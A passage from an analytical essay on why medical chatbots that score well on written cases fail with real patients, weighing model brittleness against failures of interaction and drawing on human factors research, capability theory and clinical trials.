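Brittleness has a more exact meaning in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines it as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its boundary. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond the boundary by drawing on new resources and changing priorities, as an emergency department does when casualties from a major accident arrive at once.

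Brittleness in Woods's sense depends on how steeply performance falls. Suppose two models each take four sets of cases that get progressively messier. One scores 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, and the other 95%, 94%, 91% and 40%. Both average 80%, but only the second is brittle. Most of the perturbation tests described earlier compare clean cases with a single degree of alteration, so they can detect a loss of accuracy but can't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as cases get messier.

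Robustness is a weaker property than graceful extensibility. Woods (2015) distinguishes the two in *Four Concepts for Resilience*, and slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) describe robustness as handling "well-modeled disruptions". Typos and colourful language in a perturbation test are such disruptions, because researchers thought of them in advance. A model could withstand all of them and still fail on a problem nobody had anticipated. The claim that general models keep working in edge cases therefore needs evidence of graceful extensibility, which is harder to test.

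A chatbot would stretch past the boundary by asking for the missing facts, admitting that it can't tell, or sending the patient to a person who can. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the hospital questions, far more than the general models. Refusing makes it less useful, but the doctor then knows to look elsewhere. A confident answer based on half the facts gives no such warning. By Woods's standard, failing to ask is brittle behaviour, even when the model would have been right with the missing fact. The two explanations therefore overlap unless one specifies which system is supposed to be brittle.

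### The model, the product and the person using it

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagined a computer consultant that produces a solution for a human user to accept or reject. Its designers judge it by how often its solutions are correct. In practice, the user has to gather the data (S in the chain) and filter out the bad solutions (U). Woods argued that the person and the machine should be judged as one system, and that together they should do better than either could alone.

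The joint system in the Oxford trial failed that test badly. It was worse at naming relevant conditions than the machine alone, which Woods had warned could happen, and also worse than people without the machine.

The product lies between the bare model and the joint system. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define a language model as the mathematical function that training produces. They treat hidden instructions, content filters and other additions as background conditions. By that definition, the five SymptomAI chatbots were one model under five sets of conditions, although their users had very different conversations.

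The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* notes that the Oxford team gave its models no such instructions and did not use commercial chat applications. A developer can fairly say that the trial did not test its product, but by the same reasoning, a bare model's score on written cases is not evidence about the product either.

The Oxford headache case, in which one user did not mention the sudden onset, looks different at each boundary:

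| System | What it includes | Verdict on the advice to lie down |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network | Arguable, because the model lacked the clearest clue but had others |
| Product | The model, its instructions and its interface | Failure, because nothing prompted a question about onset |
| Joint system | The product and its user | Failure, because a real patient might have stayed at home with a brain haemorrhage |

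Woods also warned that letting the machine control the interaction can harm the joint result. This warning mainly concerned skilled users who are responsible for the outcome and often know which facts matter. A patient who doesn't know that the speed of onset matters loses little by letting the chatbot choose the questions, so the warning doesn't necessarily conflict with the gains from model-led interviews in the Google study.

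### When does failure show missing competence?

Psychologists who compare different kinds of minds test whether a failure is real or only apparent by removing the suspected obstacle and checking whether the failure remains. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. When they watch puppet shows instead, they stare longer at objects that float without support, so they do know something about gravity, and poor control of their hands had hidden it.

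Removing the obstacle can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

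Firestone also recommends putting people under the same limits as the machine. Some image-recognition systems label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people have to choose from the same short list of labels, they tend to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict, even though its labels otherwise look absurd. The exam-style triage test imposed a similar limit on ChatGPT Health, but the researchers did not have a separate group of doctors answer under the same rules.

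Two studies described earlier put doctors under the same limits as a model, with opposite results. In Google's study, three doctors read the same patient conversations as the model and were less accurate. In *MedRoundsQA*, resident physicians questioned the same simulated patients as five models and did much better. By Firestone's reasoning, the models seem to interpret patients' words soundly but to have a real weakness in questioning them. The second inference is less certain because the residents never diagnosed the same cases from the full record.

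Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about what to conclude when rewording a case makes a model fail. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if performance survives minor changes in wording. On that definition, a model that gets a diagnosis wrong because of a few typos lacks the capability to make it. Millière and Rathkopf allow that a model may be competent and still fail, either because a second process in the network interferes with a sound one or because the model lacks something it needs, which they call a missing enabler. Their test is whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system that explain its successes, and researchers would have to look inside the model to apply it.

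A patient can't make that check, and gets wrong advice whether typos remove a capability or only block it. The distinction matters more to developers, who may be able to restore a blocked capability just by changing the conditions but have to train a missing one.

### A model that diagnoses but does not ask

The ketoacidosis case described earlier is a good test of these ideas. The models recognised the danger once they knew about the patient's diabetes and missed insulin, but they usually did not ask the questions that would have revealed it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, offers a way to describe this. It defines a model's capability on a task X as

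Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

Here X = 1 means that the model succeeds, and A is the state of the prerequisites, which the researcher can supply correctly, withhold, or falsify. In a consultation, the prerequisites are the facts of the case. A vignette supplies them correctly, an ordinary chat leaves the model to obtain them, and a patient who wrongly insists on having taken the insulin would supply a false one. A model that can diagnose but does not ask for the facts scores high on vignettes and low in chats, as GPT-4 did in CRAFT-MD.

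Whether a chatbot's competence is better measured by its score on written cases or its score with real users depends on the task. If the task is to name the disease that fits a set of facts, asking questions is not part of it, and a missing fact means only that the chatbot lacked information it needed to show its competence. If the task is to find out what is wrong with a patient, asking questions is part of it. Someone who says that a chatbot "has the medical knowledge" is making a claim about the first task, while a company that offers it to the public as a first point of contact is making a claim about the second.

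In the second task, a chatbot may lack the ability to ask, or it may have the ability and not use it. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The obvious way to make a chatbot try is to instruct it to take a history. In the Google study, such instructions raised accuracy without any change to the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting can bring it out and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. For ordinary complaints, the ability to ask seems to have been largely latent.

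On harder cases, however, the *MedRoundsQA* models often failed to ask the decisive questions even though they had been told to interview the patient. Better instructions can therefore fix some failures to ask, but others probably require a better model.

Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what people can do with it. Their example is a model that can't create malware by itself but lets inexperienced programmers create it. Medical chatbots can have the reverse problem, where a model may be able to recognise ketoacidosis but a patient who has it can't use the model to find that out.

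### Practical consequences

The explanations lead to different decisions about what to build and how to test it.

| | If the model is brittle | If the interaction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Will stronger models close the gap? | Yes, if they judge messy messages better | Only if they also ask and explain better |
| What needs fixing? | The model, mainly through training | The instructions, the interface and the form of the advice |
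| What must a pre-release test include? | The same facts in many wordings, and untypical cases | Real users, with their final decisions scored |
| What does a good vignette score show? | How the model does in the best conditions | How well the model judges, but not how users will do |

Better medical knowledge alone may add little to users' final accuracy, as the invented numbers in the opening section illustrate. The best model in the Nature Medicine comparison scored nine points higher on MedQA than the worst. If those nine points carried over fully to P(M|S), they would raise users' final accuracy by 2.7 points in the weak-exchange example (0.5 × 0.6 × 9) and by 6.5 points in the weak-model example (0.9 × 0.8 × 9). Stronger models may also ask better questions, but developers can't assume they will. In *AIPatient Arena*, GPT-5.5 diagnosed better than GPT-4o but covered slightly fewer of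 the facts.

Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *AI in primary care*, describe the Oxford result as a failure of communication and not simply of knowledge. They recommend that, for now, language models be used as secretaries and assistants, for example to transcribe consultations and summarise records. This is cautious, but it doesn't follow from their diagnosis alone, since a better-designed conversation might also solve a communication problem. Secretarial work also requires models to handle untidy records, and BRIDGE found even the best models unreliable at that. If brittleness is a large part of the problem, models will make mistakes in secretarial work too.

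Testing for brittleness needs no users, so a developer can run thousands of reworded cases whenever the model changes. The developer should report the worst results and how steeply accuracy falls, as well as the average. Testing the interaction requires a trial with users. Payne and colleagues argue that tools for the public must be tested with real users, and compare a model passing an exam to a person passing a driving theory test, which does not make them safe on the road.

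Such trials have to be fairly large. The Oxford control group answered 47% of cases correctly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from that to 40%, a developer would need about 780 people in each group, each answering one case. The comparison group should use whatever people would use without the chatbot, because a product can improve on its previous version and still leave users worse off than a search engine would. While the cause of the gap is uncertain, it makes sense to run the cheaper test first and then hold a trial with the models that pass.

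Under either explanation, a poor vignette score is more informative than a good one. A model that often chooses the wrong level of care from a complete description is unlikely to do better with a partial one, unless the answer format caused its errors. If models are brittle, good scores may not even rank them correctly, because clean cases do not separate sound models from fragile ones. If the interaction is at fault, the scores may rank the models' judgement correctly but still not predict which model will help users most. In the Oxford study, Command R+ came last of the three models on written cases but first in conversation.

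### Objections to each explanation

The brittleness explanation does not easily account for the results on patients' own words. Google's model read real messages at least as well as the doctors did, and six 2026 models did slightly better overall on patient-style wording than on the original vignettes when both required a letter as the answer. Defenders can reply that these are averages, mostly over common complaints or complete rewrites, and that a brittle system fails on cases at the edge of what it can handle. SymptomAI's scores leave out very short conversations and people who never saw a doctor, which are some of the cases where performance is most likely to collapse.

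That reply is fair, but it narrows the explanation. Brittleness of this kind could explain rare and dangerous mistakes, such as those on atypical emergencies, but it would not explain most of the 60-point gap in the Oxford trial, whose cases included hay fever and gallstones.

The interaction explanation can be tested, even though critics can object that it lets people blame any failure on the patient's message. It predicts that the model will get the answer right once it has the omitted fact, as the models did in the ketoacidosis case. In the asthma case with measurements, ChatGPT Health was given the warning sign and still chose the less urgent option, so interaction failure can't explain that error.

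Nor does the explanation clear the developer. Patients have always left things out, and the company decides whether its chatbot asks about them.
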